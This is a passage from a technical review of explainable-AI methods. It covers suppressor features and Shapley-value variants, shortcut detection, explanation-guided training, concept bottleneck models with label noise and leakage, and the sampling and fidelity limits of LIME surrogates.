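Diabetes and breakfast are unrelated in this model, and 15% of patients have diabetes. But once the glucose reading is known, breakfast greatly changes the estimated chance of diabetes. At the paper's noise level, a reading of 130 implies a 97% chance of diabetes if the patient's carbohydrate intake was 30, and a 0.2% chance if it was 90, because the bigger breakfast accounts for the high reading. Under ordinary Shapley values, carbohydrates therefore count as evidence against diabetes, and a careless reader might infer that a large breakfast protects against it.

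Martin and Haufe change the calculation to set the other features to given values by intervention instead of observing them. Setting a patient's glucose to 130 cuts its link to both breakfast and diabetes, so breakfast gets a score of zero. The coins in the other example still get credit. But the method requires already knowing what causes what, which observational data generally can't show.

### Is it an error to credit a suppressor?

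In the April 2026 revision of their paper, Haufe and colleagues argue that current attribution methods cannot reliably serve the main purposes people claim for them, including checking models and data, discovering scientific relationships, and finding ways to change an outcome. In their view, these purposes all assume that a highlighted feature is associated with the target.

The natural reply is that the scores correctly describe a model that does use $x_2$. Chen and colleagues defended this position in 2020, before the current version of the criticism appeared. They wrote that being true to the model is best for most applications of explainable AI, because the goal is usually to explain the model.

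An engineer would have good reason to agree, because if replacing a sensor removed the correlation between the noise in the two features, accuracy would fall from 97% to 81%. An explanation that gave $x_2$ zero importance would conceal this dependence. Haufe and colleagues themselves mention a developer who wants a list of the features a model uses in order to remove the rest. Their requirement seems too strict for this sort of debugging.

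Their argument is stronger when the reader has to decide whether the model's use of a feature is acceptable. Their example is a hiring model with a non-zero weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model might be using sex to predict performance, or to remove an irrelevant effect of sex from another feature. In the second case, banning the attribute could backfire. In the worked example, the classifier's score has no correlation with $x_2$. After retraining on $x_1$ alone, the correlation would be 0.53, because the noise in $x_1$ would no longer be cancelled.

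Haufe and colleagues question what it means for a model to use a feature. In their example, $x_1 = y - x_2$, and the model adds the two features to recover $y$. If $x_2$ changed in the real world, $x_1$ would change by the opposite amount and the output would stay the same. If someone edited $x_2$ in the data file and left $x_1$ alone, the output would change. Most attribution methods measure something closer to the effect of the edit, but many readers are interested in the effect of the real-world change.

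The objection holds for scientific discovery and for changing outcomes. Even the statistical association property isn't enough for choosing interventions. In the worked example, $x_1$ is strongly associated with the label, but changing $x_1$ would not change the label, because $x_1$ is a measurement of it. Haufe and colleagues therefore call the property necessary but not sufficient.

They also say that suppressors are common in real data, and suggest that in photographs, examples include lighting, weather and objects that block the view. These examples are plausible, but they don't show how often suppressors mislead people in practice. The clearest demonstrations come from linear models with artificial data.

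### The debate over Shapley values

Researchers have argued for years about the related choice of how to calculate Shapley values. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) pointed out that several calculations share this name but use the model and the data in different ways. The interventional version can evaluate the model on impossible inputs, such as a house with the latitude of one city and the longitude of another. The conditional version avoids these but can assign importance to features that the model doesn't use, as it did with body mass index in the mortality model.

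Chen and colleagues called the interventional version "true to the model" and the conditional version "true to the data". They noted that crediting unused features can be useful because it may reveal that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature its developers left out. They also found that some of the difference between the two versions comes from the model. An elastic net is a linear model that tends to spread weight across correlated features, so the model itself already shares some of the credit among them.

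By 2026, several papers held that the two versions suit different questions, but they still disagreed about which to use by default. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program, default to the interventional version. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) also prefers it as the default but recommends reporting both when features are strongly correlated. In its tests, switching to conditional sampling for the most correlated features changed the rankings more on California house prices, where Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings was 0.47 to 0.58, than on insurance data, where it was about 0.8.

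*Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) is more critical of the conditional version. Many features of a program file are linked or repeat the same information, and the paper proves that adding redundant copies of a feature changes the conditional values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends that every paper name the version it computes.

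That would help, but it would not solve the problem of suppressors. Both versions credited $x_2$ in the worked example, with 0.64 and 0.31. An explanation that is true to the data in Chen and colleagues' sense can still credit a feature unrelated to the label, such as $x_2$, because $x_2$ helps to predict the label once $x_1$ is known.

### Suppressors and shortcuts

Unlike a suppressor, a shortcut predicts the label by itself, at least in the training data. Badgeley and colleagues reported in 2019 that a network trained to detect hip fractures in X-rays relied on the type of scanner, a case that Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) cite in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*.

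The network could have used scanner type as a shortcut or as a suppressor. If a hospital used one scanner for most of its emergency patients, scanner type would be associated with fractures, and the network could partly guess the diagnosis from it. This shortcut would fail at a hospital that assigned patients to scanners differently. If fractures were equally common among patients on both scanners but one scanner produced darker images, the network might use scanner type as a suppressor to correct for brightness. Relying on it could be sensible as long as the new hospital had the same scanners.

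A heat map that highlighted marks left by the scanner could look the same in both cases. *Feature salience* makes this point about watermarks and concludes that attributions alone can't distinguish the two cases. The statistical association property would not rule out the shortcut either, because the association is real in the training data. An investigator would have to check whether scanner type alone predicts fractures and, if so, why.

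### When nobody knows which shortcut to look for

Someone can only run that check if they suspect the scanner. In many demonstrations of explanation methods, the researchers planted the shortcut, so they know where to look. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) tested these methods for cases where the user doesn't know the shortcut in advance.

The experiments used hand X-rays labelled by bone age, knee X-rays labelled by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. Each training set had one of three artificial shortcuts added to a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. For example, every hand X-ray of a child in the pre-puberty group might have the tag.

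To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the shortcut to images from other classes and measured how often the prediction switched to the class with the shortcut. They required a rate above 85%. For comparison, they trained normal networks with rates below 10% for every shortcut and class.

The researchers then compared each network's heat maps with a reference map that marked only the shortcut, using SSIM, the same rather crude measure of visual similarity as in the bird-and-dog study. These are the results for gradient maps of images that contained the shortcut:

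| Task | Network relies on tag | Normal network, tagged image | Network relies on blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Knee arthritis | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Dog breed | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.29 |

The maps were fairly good at marking a visible tag that the network relied on, but poor at marking the blur. They also marked the tag for networks that ignored it. For dog breeds, the normal network's maps matched the reference slightly better than the maps from the network that relied on the tag.

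The researchers next compared the two networks' maps of ordinary images without the tag, imagining an investigator who had no others. For bone age, three of the four attribution methods gave similarities of 0.35 to 0.39. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown tag. However, their own rule of thumb counts such scores as weak similarity, so the maps did differ. The conclusion is probably still right in practice, because an investigator normally has one network and nothing to compare it with. Comparing normal networks trained from different random seeds would show how much of the difference was due to the tag.

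Methods that don't use heat maps had the same limitation. TCAV measures how sensitive a prediction is to a concept that the user defines with example images. When the researchers tested for the tag, the stripes and the blur, it detected the first two but not the blur. When they tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, the results did not differ significantly between the two kinds of network. Influence scores could find training images with the tag if the investigator started from a test image that had it.

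Finally, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 for "definitely not" to 5 for "definitely". About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers randomly chose who received a warning about possible shortcuts. The median ratings for networks that relied on a shortcut were:

| Explanation | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
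| SmoothGrad heat maps | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influence scores | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations made people less confident in the network but did not lead them to reject it. Influence scores also lowered the rating of the normal network from 4 to 3, so some of the drop in confidence may have been general doubt. The median rating was on the negative side of the scale only among people who had both the warning and TCAV, which could present the shortcut as a named concept.

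The experiment gives good reason to doubt that developers can rule out a shortcut by finding nothing strange in a set of heat maps. However, the shortcuts were artificial, and medians on a five-point scale are a coarse measure.

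## Networks trained to explain themselves

Training a network only to predict does not constrain its explanations, so one remedy is to include the explanation in the training loss. Developers can penalise the network when its saliency map highlights features that people have marked as irrelevant, or make it predict named concepts first and derive its answer from them. Both methods need extra labels from people, and those labels can be wrong. Both also add a training objective, and the network may score better on it without changing in the way the developers wanted.

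### Penalising gradients on irrelevant features

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, trained networks with the loss

$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 +\; \lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

The first term is the usual loss for predicting the labels, and the last keeps the weights $\theta$ small. In the middle term, $A_{nd}$ is 1 if someone marked feature $d$ of example $n$ as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. Training therefore makes the network's output less sensitive to small changes in the marked features. Ross and colleagues penalized large gradients at irrelevant features, rather than rewarding them at relevant ones, because a confident network can have small gradients even at features it relies on.

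The penalty uses log-probabilities, so a network cannot reduce it by adding the same function to every logit. But the penalty is weak for ambiguous examples. With two classes, the gradient of the bracketed sum is $(1-2p)$ times the gradient of the log-odds, so it is zero when $p$ is 0.5, however much the network relies on a marked feature.

The researchers first tried the penalty on five-by-five-pixel images that either of two rules could classify. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. With ordinary training, the network learned the corner rule from every random start. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, the large gradients moved to the top row. They had to mark about 1,000 images, or 5% of the dataset, for this to work, although 50 were enough if every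 training batch included some of them.

The evidence for that switch is the gradient map, which the penalty itself controls. Images that satisfied only one of the rules would have been a stronger test. In a second experiment, which comes closer to such a test, Ross and colleagues added a grey square to images of handwritten digits. Its shade revealed the digit in training but was random in the test set. Without the penalty, the network scored 55% on the test set, compared with 96% on normal digits. They report that the penalty overcame the problem.

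Sometimes nobody can say in advance which features are irrelevant. One proposed method for these cases is to train a network, mark the features with the largest gradients, and train another network that has to avoid them. An expert can then choose among several accurate networks that rely on different features.

### Whether the network changes or only its map

Ross and colleagues reasoned that if explanations faithfully describe a network, constraining the explanations should also change the network. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, using pictures of clothes pasted onto small photographs. They added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background that matched the garment, or a colour tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images, and for the main test they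 assigned it at random.

Two of their training methods constrained the map, one by penalising attribution outside the garment and the other by rewarding similarity between the map and the garment's outline. On average, these methods raised the share of attribution inside the garment by up to 14 percentage points, but raised accuracy with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. The researchers chose the strength of each penalty based on accuracy with random shortcuts, which, if anything, should have favoured the penalties.

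Maps from gradient-based explanation methods, the type used in training, improved most. Maps from LIME, SHAP and occlusion improved less, and did so less consistently. If the networks had started to rely on the garment, all the methods should have shown it.

Since adding the same term to every logit leaves the predictions unchanged, a network can even have a perfect gradient map without relying on the garment, if the map comes from a single logit. Subtract the largest logit from all of them, then add a function $h$ that depends only on the garment's pixels:

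$$f_i'(x) = f_i(x) - \max_j f_j(x) + h(x)$$

The logit of the predicted class is now exactly $h(x)$, so its gradient lies entirely on the garment, even if the network uses the coloured square to choose the class. There is no evidence that training finds this solution. However, Dembinsky and colleagues computed their saliency maps from single logits, so something similar could have contributed to the gap between the maps and the accuracy.

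Another method used the garment's outline to change the training data instead of the map. It added copies of each image in which a plain background replaced everything except the garment. This raised accuracy with random shortcuts by up to 4.8 points on average. It also made networks better at recognising garments without the shortcut, most clearly for coloured squares and for backgrounds that matched the garment 95% of the time. It helped less with tints, because the garment in the copy kept its tint.

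Dembinsky and colleagues also measured faithfulness by removing pixels in the order the map ranked them, and then in reverse order. If the map is faithful, the prediction should change quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. In one setting with the coloured square, combining all the training methods raised accuracy and shifted both the network and the maps towards the garment, but faithfulness scores fell. The researchers think the maps shifted further than the network did.

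That is plausible, but there is another possible reason. Removing a few pixels can destroy a small square, whereas a network that recognises a whole garment may still do so after many are removed, so its score could be lower even if the map were perfect. The experiment is evidence that a good-looking map doesn't prove a change in behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that the new maps were unfaithful.

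### Errors in the guide maps

Someone has to supply the outlines or marks that such training uses, and these marks can be wrong. In *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the quality of such guides. Their method trains a network to resist small malicious changes to its input and to produce Grad-CAM maps that resemble a guide. By default, the guide is a greyscale copy of the photograph, which needs no human labour but marks bright areas instead of objects.

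The researchers trained on one collection of photographs, apparently Caltech101, and tested on others. (A caption names a different training set, but the default results match those for Caltech101 elsewhere in the paper.) These are the accuracies on two of the other collections:

| Guide map | VOC2007 | SUN09 |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale copy | 46.6% | 39.0% |
| Greyscale copy, mild noise | 46.6% | 38.6% |
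| Greyscale copy, heavy noise | 41.0% | 37.4% |
| Drawn by people | 56.8% | 45.4% |

Mild noise made almost no difference, while heavy noise lowered the score by 5.6 points on VOC2007 and 1.6 on SUN09. Replacing the greyscale copy with human guides made a larger difference than either level of noise. On VOC2007, ordinary training without a guide reached 48.0%, slightly more than the full method with its default guide.

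The added noise was random at every pixel. As with class labels, systematic mistakes could do more harm. If annotators of skin photographs always included the ruler beside a mole in the guide, the network would learn to focus on rulers.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model has its explanation built in. The first stage, $g$, predicts the named concepts, such as "grey back" or "orange beak", and the second stage, $h$, predicts the class from them alone. Developers often train both stages together. In a slightly adapted form, Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, give the joint loss as

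$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}\big(y,\, h(g(x))\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}}\big(c,\, g(x)\big)$$

where $y$ is the class label, $c$ is the list of concept labels and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count.

The design also lets a user correct the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly predicts "orange beak" for a bird with a black beak, the user can change that concept, and the second stage recomputes the species without retraining.

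These explanations depend on the concept labels. A dataset with 112 concepts needs 112 yes-or-no answers for every photograph, which gives annotators many more chances to make a mistake than a single species label does. Training also adds errors. Developers often crop photographs at random to make the training data more varied, and a crop may cut off the tail of a bird that is still labelled "grey tail".

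### What wrong concept labels do

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, flipped concept labels at random in CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. The last column below shows the accuracy after a user has corrected every concept:

| Labels flipped | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy | With all concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
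| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 95.7% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

At 85.4% concept accuracy, a network gets about 16 of the 112 concepts wrong for each bird, compared with about four when the labels are correct.

The mistakes are also concentrated in the concepts that matter most for recognising species. Park and colleagues found that about 23% of the concepts accounted for most of the damage. With 40% of the labels flipped, the model was right about these concepts only 39.6% of the time, and about the rest 98.6% of the time. For 189 of the 200 species, the five most important concepts all belonged to this vulnerable group. A likely reason is that many concepts are rare. A network that always predicts that a rare concept is absent will usually be right, but it will be wrong about the few birds that the concept distinguishes.

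Flipping 40% of the labels also harmed the second stage, which misidentified nearly half the birds even when it received perfect concepts. For one sparrow, it gave almost no weight to "grey back", which had been among the most important concepts before the labels were flipped. A user could therefore find that all the concepts were correct and still get the wrong species.

Wrong species labels did little harm by comparison. Park and colleagues attribute this to the second stage, a single linear layer with little capacity to memorise mistakes. The damage from wrong concept labels also depends on the dataset. Flipping 30% of them lowered accuracy by 51 points for the birds but by only 9.4 for AwA2, a set of photographs of 50 kinds of animal.

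Users with limited time can repair some of the damage by correcting the concepts whose predictions are most uncertain. With 20% of the labels flipped, correcting the ten most uncertain concepts raised species accuracy from 50.3% to 82.0%, while correcting ten random ones raised it to 62.1%. With 40% flipped, correcting the ten most uncertain concepts raised accuracy only from 4.0% to 10.7%. Sharpness-aware training added a few points at most.

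### A loss based on preferences

Penaloza and colleagues changed the concept loss instead. Their version borrows from a technique for training language models on pairs of better and worse answers. For each photograph, the network draws a sample $c'$ from its own concept predictions, and the loss treats the recorded label $c$ as better than the sample, without assuming that it is correct. In the basic version, the loss for one concept is

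$$-\log \sigma\big(\log \pi(c \mid x) - \log \pi(c' \mid x)\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the network gives to each answer and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. If the sample agrees with the label, the loss is a constant and nothing changes. If they disagree, the formula simplifies to $-\log \pi(c \mid x)$, the ordinary loss. Disagreement has a probability of $1-\pi(c \mid x)$, so on average the force on the concept's logit is $(1-\pi)^2$ instead of $1-\pi$.

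The paper proves that wrong labels distort this loss's gradient less than the ordinary one's. This guarantee is weak because it follows simply from the new loss having smaller gradients, and halving the ordinary loss would achieve the same. Relative to correct labels, wrong ones may even count for more under the new loss. Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.9 to a correct label and 0.1 to a wrong one. The wrong label has 9 times the effect of the correct one under the ordinary loss (0.9 against 0.1) and 81 times under the new loss (0.81 against 0.01). The benefit may come later in training. Once the network gives a wrong label a probability of 0.9, the new loss pushes it towards memorising that label completely only a tenth as strongly as the ordinary loss would.

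The new loss worked well in experiments where between 10% and 40% of the concept labels in photographs of birds, animals and faces were flipped. Class accuracy fell least in concept bottleneck models trained with the new loss, and at 40% some of them still outperformed more complex models trained with the ordinary loss. User corrections remained effective at the lower rates but were much less effective at 40%.

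A more realistic test added more errors where annotators had been less confident about the bird concepts. The researchers flipped 10% of the labels with the highest confidence rating and up to 40% of those with the lowest. Species accuracy was 79.3% with the new loss and 73.3% with the ordinary one. But the new loss was also ahead without added errors, by 80.0% to 75.3%, so most of the six-point advantage was not due to them. Penaloza and colleagues would reply that cropping produces wrong labels even in a clean dataset.

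The ordinary model lost only two points in this test, whereas flipping 10% of the labels caused a 16.6-point drop in the experiments by Park and colleagues. The two groups used different image networks, which may explain part of the gap. Penaloza and colleagues' use of joint training may also have helped, because it lets the class loss preserve information in the concept scores that the concept labels don't describe.

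### Leakage through the concept scores

This extra information is called leakage. A concept score is a number rather than a yes or no, and small differences in that number can give the second stage information unrelated to the concept.

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of two gull species, both with orange beaks, and "orange beak" is the only concept. A model that used the concept as intended would give every bird the same score, say a probability of 0.99, and would have to guess the species. Its average concept loss would be 0.010, and its species loss would be 0.693, the loss from giving each species a probability of 0.5.

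Now suppose that the first stage recognises the species by their wings and gives the concept a probability of 0.95 for species A and 0.99 for species B. As logits, these are 2.94 and 4.60. The second stage can subtract the midpoint, 3.77, and multiply by 5, which identifies the species with 98% confidence. The two losses are then:

| | Concept loss | Species loss | Total with $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
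| Same score for both species | 0.010 | 0.693 | 0.703 |
| Different scores | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.047 |

The joint loss strongly favours leakage, and would favour it for any $\lambda$ below about 33. Even a higher $\lambda$ would not prevent leakage, because the second stage could multiply by more than 5, so that a smaller difference would be enough. Concept accuracy is 100% in both cases. The displayed explanation is that the bird is species B because its beak is orange, although the model relied on the wings.

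Leakage also interferes with corrections. To set a concept to "yes", developers usually replace its logit with the 95th percentile of its values in the training data, which is 4.60 in this example. If a user correctly confirms that a gull of species A has an orange beak, the model will change its answer to species B.

Separate groups led by Margeloiu and Mahinpei described leakage in 2021. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega trace it to the loss, which requires each score to predict its concept but doesn't stop it from carrying other information. Leakage helps the model predict the class whenever the concepts don't fully determine it, which is usually the case in practice.

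Their clearest evidence comes from Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated pictures of simple objects in a room. The task was to name the object's shape, and the concepts described other properties that are little help in identifying it. Variants of the model that pass only yes-or-no answers to the second stage were right 29.7% of the time. The standard concept bottleneck model was right every time, so most of its accuracy must have come from leakage.

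But the class loss isn't the only cause. Knowing the standard model's scores also removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about the scene's orientation, which was irrelevant to the task. Networks often keep information that the loss doesn't penalize them for keeping.

### Limiting what each score can carry

Almudévar and colleagues propose a minimal concept bottleneck model, which adds a third term to the loss. Up to constant factors, it is

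$$\gamma \sum_j \big(z_j - m_j\big)^2, \qquad m_j = \begin{cases} 3 & \text{if concept } j \text{ is present} \\ -3 & \text{if it is absent} \end{cases}$$

where $z_j$ is the score for concept $j$ before noise and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every score. In the example of the gulls, the penalty would pull both 2.94 and 4.60 towards 3, and the noise would drown out small remaining differences. A user's correction would set the score to the fixed value instead of a percentile.

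To measure leakage, the researchers calculated what share of the uncertainty about other properties the scores removed, beyond what the concepts already revealed. These properties were the floor and wall colours for Shapes3D, and visual attributes left out of the concept list for CIFAR-10.

| Model | Leakage, Shapes3D | Accuracy, Shapes3D | Leakage, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
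| Ordinary network | 45.5% | 100% | 19.8% | 72.1% |
| Concept bottleneck | 18.1% | 100% | 18.5% | 73.8% |
| Minimal, low $\gamma$ | 2.5% | 100% | 18.0% | 72.4% |
| Minimal, medium $\gamma$ | 0.2% | 32.2% | 18.1% | 70.8% |
| Minimal, high $\gamma$ | 0.0% | 30.1% | 17.6% | 70.5% |

On Shapes3D, a strong enough penalty removed the leakage, and accuracy fell to about what the concepts alone can support. Almudévar and colleagues argue that the drop isn't a defect, because the lost accuracy never came from the concepts. A developer who needs that accuracy may disagree, but the remedy would be to add better concepts.

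The row for low $\gamma$ shows a weakness in the measure. Leakage appears to be almost gone, yet the model still classifies every shape correctly, so the scores must have carried information about the shape itself, which the measure doesn't capture.

On the real photographs in CIFAR-10, the penalty barely reduced leakage at any strength. The researchers concede that complete removal is difficult for such varied images. Corrections still became more reliable on CIFAR-10 and on the bird images. Correcting many concepts in the standard model could increase the number of errors, while the minimal model generally improved as users corrected more concepts.

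None of these studies tested the minimal model with wrong concept labels. Leakage can protect accuracy when the concept labels are bad, because the class loss can train the model to pass on useful information that the labels lack. A model without leakage has to rely on its concepts, so labelling mistakes would probably do more harm to its predictions. The mistakes would be easier to notice, though, because accuracy would fall instead of staying high while the explanations were wrong.

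### Concept labels for language models

Researchers have also begun to build concept bottlenecks into language models. Park and colleagues expect their findings to apply there too, because these models have the same two stages, but they did not test this. Few established text datasets have concept labels.

Developers increasingly use language models to produce the concepts or their labels, which is much cheaper than paying annotators. GPT-3, for example, produced the attributes in the CIFAR-10 experiment. Park and colleagues call for a systematic study of the errors in such labels. Independent random flips are probably a poor model of these errors. If a language model wrongly associates a species with yellow beaks, it may repeat the mistake for every photograph of that species, and a concept predictor trained on those labels would learn the same mistake.

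## Simple stand-in models and sampled estimates: LIME, SHAP and smoothed gradients

To explain an existing network without retraining it, people often approximate it with something simpler. LIME fits a linear model around one input, while SHAP and smoothed gradients average the network's behaviour over many altered inputs and usually estimate that average from a sample. Both kinds of approximation can add their own errors.

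### Fitting a linear model around one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". Their premise is that a network may be too complicated to describe as a whole but still behave simply near one input. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, set out the steps for a photograph:

1. Divide the photograph into segments of similar pixels. Each segment becomes an on/off feature, where 1 shows the segment and 0 hides it.
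2. Create altered copies by hiding random segments, and record the probability that the network gives the class for each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from the on/off features.

The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the model $g$ that minimises

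$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

where $f$ is the network, $z$ is an altered copy and $z'$ is its list of ones and zeros. $D$ is the distance from the original, and the width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The term $\Omega$ keeps the explanation short, for example by limiting the number of features.

The usual measure of fidelity is

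$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (f-g)^2}{\sum (f-\bar f)^2}$$

where $\bar f$ is the network's average output over the samples. A perfect match gives 1. A surrogate no better than always predicting the average gives 0, and a worse one gives a negative number.

LIME can expose real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a text classifier (not a neural network) that distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. For one post, LIME highlighted words such as "Posting", which is unrelated to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class.

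The on/off features limit what LIME can explain, however. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues note that showing or hiding segments cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone covers the whole picture.

### What a linear model does to AND and XOR

Two small functions show what happens when features interact. Each has two on/off features. AND outputs 1 only if both are on, and XOR outputs 1 only if exactly one is on. With equal weights on all four combinations, the best linear fits are:

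| Features | AND | Linear fit | XOR | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 |

For AND, the average output is 0.5 when a feature is on and 0 when it is off, so both coefficients are 0.5. The squared errors add up to 0.25 and the total variation is 0.75, which gives an $R^2$ of 2/3. The explanation correctly gives the features equal importance, but it wrongly suggests that turning on either one alone raises the output by 0.5.

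For XOR, the average output is 0.5 whether a feature is on or off, so both coefficients and $R^2$ are 0. Someone who saw only the coefficients would conclude that neither feature matters, although changing either one always flips the output. The $R^2$ of 0 is a clear warning, if the software displays it.

Segments of real photographs interact too. Sokol and Flach used LIME to explain why the image network Inception v3 had classified a photograph as an Eskimo dog with 83% probability. LIME gave the two most important segments coefficients of 0.4 and 0.3. With only the first segment visible, the probability was still 77%. Revealing the second as well raised it to only 81%, so the two segments largely provided the same evidence.

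### Sampling noise

Thirty segments can be combined in more than a billion ways, so LIME has to sample the combinations. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) calls LIME unstable by design, because it draws new samples and fits a new model each time it runs. The coefficients for the same input can therefore differ between runs in size or even sign.

In the XOR example, with $n$ random samples and equal weights, each coefficient varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. This is 0.1 at 100 samples, so a feature might appear to support the output in one run and oppose it in the next. At 5,000 samples, the standard deviation falls to 0.014.

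Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to sampling noise because it gives distant samples less weight. This weighting helps if the distant samples are the erratic ones, but it also reduces the effective number of samples, which makes the noise worse.

The simplest remedy is to draw more samples. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) lists variants of LIME that choose the samples by a fixed procedure or adapt the sampling until the explanation is stable. In the paper's tests on eight tabular datasets, ordinary linear LIME was already very stable. The average cosine similarity between repeated explanations of the same input was at least 0.98 on every dataset, where 1 means the coefficients are in identical proportions. This measure depends mostly on the large coefficients, so small ones could still have changed sign.

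Explanations could be stable without being accurate. On a dataset of handwritten digits, linear LIME had a stability of 0.98 but an $R^2$ of 0.24. Repeated runs gave similar explanations because they all fitted nearly the same poor linear model.

### The width of the neighbourhood

In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) found that a smaller neighbourhood can make the linear model less accurate, although it should make it more accurate if the network is simple near the input. They explained predictions about wines by a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. The standard neighbourhood width for tabular data is 0.75, which they say is given without further explanation. Lowering it to 0.1 made every coefficient zero, and raising it to 100 changed the ranking of the features.

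Gaudel and colleagues attribute the zeros to how LIME weights its samples. LIME generates the samples without regard to the width, then uses the width to weight them. As the width goes to zero, almost all the weight falls on the original input, and a single point is not enough to measure how the output changes.

The XOR example shows how this produces a blank explanation. Common LIME software fits a ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. Suppose the input is (1, 1), there are 250 samples of each combination, the squared distance is the number of features switched off, and the penalty is the sum of the squared coefficients. With $k = e^{-1/\sigma^2}$, solving the regression gives both features the coefficient

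$$-\frac{k(1-k)}{(1+k)(k+0.004)}$$

| Width $\sigma$ | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Very large | 0 |
| 1 | −0.46 |
| 0.5 | −0.79 |
| 0.4 | −0.32 |
| 0.3 | −0.004 |

The correct local coefficient for each feature is −1, because switching on either feature while the other is on lowers the output from 1 to 0. Narrowing the neighbourhood at first brings the coefficients closer to −1. Narrowing it further gives the samples with a feature switched off so little weight that the penalty reduces both coefficients to zero.

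Gaudel and colleagues' remedy, also called S-LIME, draws samples at a distance that matches the width and gives them all equal weight. For images, it partly dims segments instead of hiding them completely. As the width shrinks, the coefficients approach the gradient instead of zero. The method does not work for text, because a word cannot be partly present. For a random forest, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, so a very small width is still useless.

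### Samples unlike real data

A photograph with most of its segments hidden is unlike anything in the training data, and the network's response depends on how the software hides them. LIME normally fills a hidden segment with its average colour. Sokol and Flach point out that this preserves outlines wherever segments follow the edges of objects, which may be enough for the network to recognise the class. When they instead blacked out everything except the most important segment of the Eskimo dog picture, the network's top answer became "Siberian husky", at 59%. A linear model fitted to images with blacked-out segments would therefore have learned from different data than one fitted to images with average-colour segments.

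Tabular samples have the same problem if the software changes each column separately and produces, say, a two-year-old with a mortgage. A dishonest developer can exploit this by building a classifier that responds differently to real records and to artificial samples. Vascotto and colleagues cite an earlier demonstration that this can make LIME and SHAP explanations of a biased classifier look unbiased.

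One remedy is to sample inputs that resemble the data. Vascotto and colleagues do this when they test how robust explanations are. One LIME variant that Bouyahia and Kalogeratos list also builds its neighbourhoods this way, although setting it up requires knowledge of the subject. But if two features almost always change together in the data, they will do the same in realistic samples, and it will be hard to tell from the surrogate which of them the network uses.

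### Surrogates that fit better

A linear model cannot fit XOR well across all four combinations, even with more samples and a better width. A small decision tree can fit both AND and XOR exactly by checking one feature and then the other. Sokol and Flach use trees for this reason and show that, under certain conditions, a tree can match the network perfectly on the on/off samples.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos compared three surrogates for a network with four hidden layers. The third was a neural decision tree, in which gradual transitions replace the sharp splits of an ordinary tree. The average $R^2$ was:

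| Dataset | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| California Housing | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Wine | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Covertype | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Iris | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
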